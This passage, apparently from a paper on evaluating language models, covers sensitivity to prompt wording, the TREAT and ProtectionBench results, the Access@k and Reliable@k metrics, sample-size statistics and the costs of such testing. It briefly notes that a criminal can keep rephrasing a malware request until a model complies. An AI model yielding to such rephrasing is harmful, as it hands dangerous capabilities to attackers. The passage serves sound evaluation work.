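Some recent benchmarks include parts of such a protocol. *TREAT* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) tested 26 models on software tasks with three prompts per task, one from an established benchmark and two paraphrases of it written by GPT-4o and checked by hand. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank ranged from 3rd to 18th depending on the prompt.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. On code review, 24 of the 26 models scored between 29.0% and 31.7%, so a shift of one point could move a model past many others. Using three prompts is better than using one, but if scores differ by 3 points between wordings, wording alone still leaves an error of 1.7 points.

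Gao and colleagues also asked 16 models to predict the output of programs that had been altered in ways that don't change what they compute. Performance fell by 14.1% on average, though GPT-5's average performance didn't change. Three of the four kinds of alteration add misleading comments, printed messages or hints, so the drop partly measures how easily a model is misled. TREAT compares models, so it doesn't test whether one prompting method keeps its advantage over another.

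ProtectionBench, presented in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), checks wording more carefully. It measures how often a model attends first to a person or animal in little danger while an object faces greater damage. In one question, a dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The benchmark has 285 such questions based on 34 situations, and its intervals come from resampling whole situations.

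For the wording check, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each question once, and two other models removed any rewrite that changed the meaning, sounded unnatural or was too similar to the original. Four of the nine models then answered each of the remaining 262 questions four times. None of the four showed a statistically significant change. But for Jev 1.13, the interval for the share of responses that put the person or animal first ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a substantial effect on that model remains possible.

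As in the earlier rewording experiments, stable averages could hide changes in individual choices. With only one rewrite per question, the check provides little evidence of how many choices depend on wording. Li and colleagues sensibly claim only that the results are robust to the rewrites they tested.

A person also checked 100 of the scorer's final labels and agreed with all of them, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. However, the two models that did the first round of labelling agreed on 99% of responses from the models accessed online but only 84% of those from the Qwen models. A sample with more Qwen responses would have better tested the labels most likely to be wrong.

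### Matching the summary to the purpose

The same results can support different conclusions depending on how the evaluator summarizes them. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its responses on ProtectionBench, compared with 17% for Kimi K3. But Kimi did so at least once in four attempts on 38% of the questions, compared with 35% for Sol. Both summaries are valid, but the first measures how often a model makes this choice, and the second measures how many questions it makes it on at least once.

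Someone searching for a dangerous capability needs to know whether the model succeeds under at least one wording. If a model can write working malware, a criminal can keep rephrasing the request until it does, even if most wordings fail. But a developer who claims that a medical assistant is dependable needs it to succeed under every reasonable wording, because patients won't know that another phrasing would have produced the right answer. Average accuracy is appropriate for tasks like sorting large volumes of email, where each mistake does about the same harm and users don't retry.

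Access@*k* and Reliable@*k* measure the first two kinds of success, and the choice between them can change which model ranks higher. On BFCL, the benchmark of calls to software tools, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average over all wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 but 6.8 points behind on Access@5. A developer would prefer GPT-5.4-Mini for software that has to work every time.

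Repeating one prompt isn't a good substitute for varying its wording. Faghih and colleagues compared five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. Using different wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of all five succeeding by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Only repeating a prompt will therefore tend to make a safety team underestimate what a model can do and a product team overestimate how reliable it is.

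Both summaries also require testing enough wordings. If a dangerous request works in 5% of wordings, a test of five random wordings will miss it 77% of the time, and testing about 60 reduces the chance of missing it to 5%. A model that answers a question correctly in seven wordings out of seven could still fail on as many as a third of all wordings. An evaluator can be more confident about the average over many questions than about any single question.

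Raising a model's success rate to the power *k* also tends to overestimate Reliable@*k* when the sample is small. If a model succeeds under six of seven wordings, this method estimates Reliable@5 as (6/7)⁵, or 0.46. But only six of the 21 ways to pick five of those wordings avoid the failure, so the unbiased estimate, which Faghih and colleagues use, is 0.29.

The purpose of an evaluation also determines which scoring errors do the most harm. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes, there is a 64% chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts at a task the model can't do. A team looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore have a person check every reported success. When the aim is to show that a model is dependable, reported failures need checking most, because one correct answer marked wrong turns a perfect record into a failure.

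### Cost, arbitrary choices and comparability

The most obvious objection to this evaluation is its cost. With two prompts, two sources, three models and 1,000 questions per source, the company needs 12,000 calls, compared with 2,000 for a conventional test. Spreading 12 wordings over the questions adds no calls. Testing every question in every wording would raise the total to 144,000, but the company doesn't need to do that to estimate an average gain.

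Repeating the optimization requires more model calls, and labelling a second source takes people's time. The company can limit this work by starting with the tests that take the least work. If the gain disappears when it tries more wordings on the original emails, it has little reason to label emails from another firm. Someone who will use a prompt for an afternoon and read every answer can skip most of the protocol.

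A harder objection to answer is that the choice of shifted data is arbitrary. An author can pick a second dataset on which the method does well, and a critic can always find another on which it fails. Stating the claim in advance helps, because a claim about new products has to be tested on emails about new products. But the choice of the original benchmark was arbitrary too. Ailem and colleagues argue that no single distribution of questions is right for everyone, because the right distribution depends on the use.

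Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by reporting the gain for each kind of input. Suppose the new prompt gains 8 points on billing emails and loses 4 on technical ones. A company whose emails are three-quarters billing can expect to gain 5 points, while one with the opposite mix can expect to lose 1. Both companies can calculate this from the same published results, as long as their billing and technical emails resemble the ones in the test.

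Varied tests might also make results impossible to compare between papers, but researchers can prevent this by still reporting the score with the standard wording on the standard benchmark. They can also publish their wordings, which questions each wording was used for, and the models' answers. Maia Polo and colleagues have released their MMLU results for all 100 templates, so later researchers can use the same pool. However, developers can tune their prompts and models to a public pool, so benchmark maintainers should keep some wordings private.
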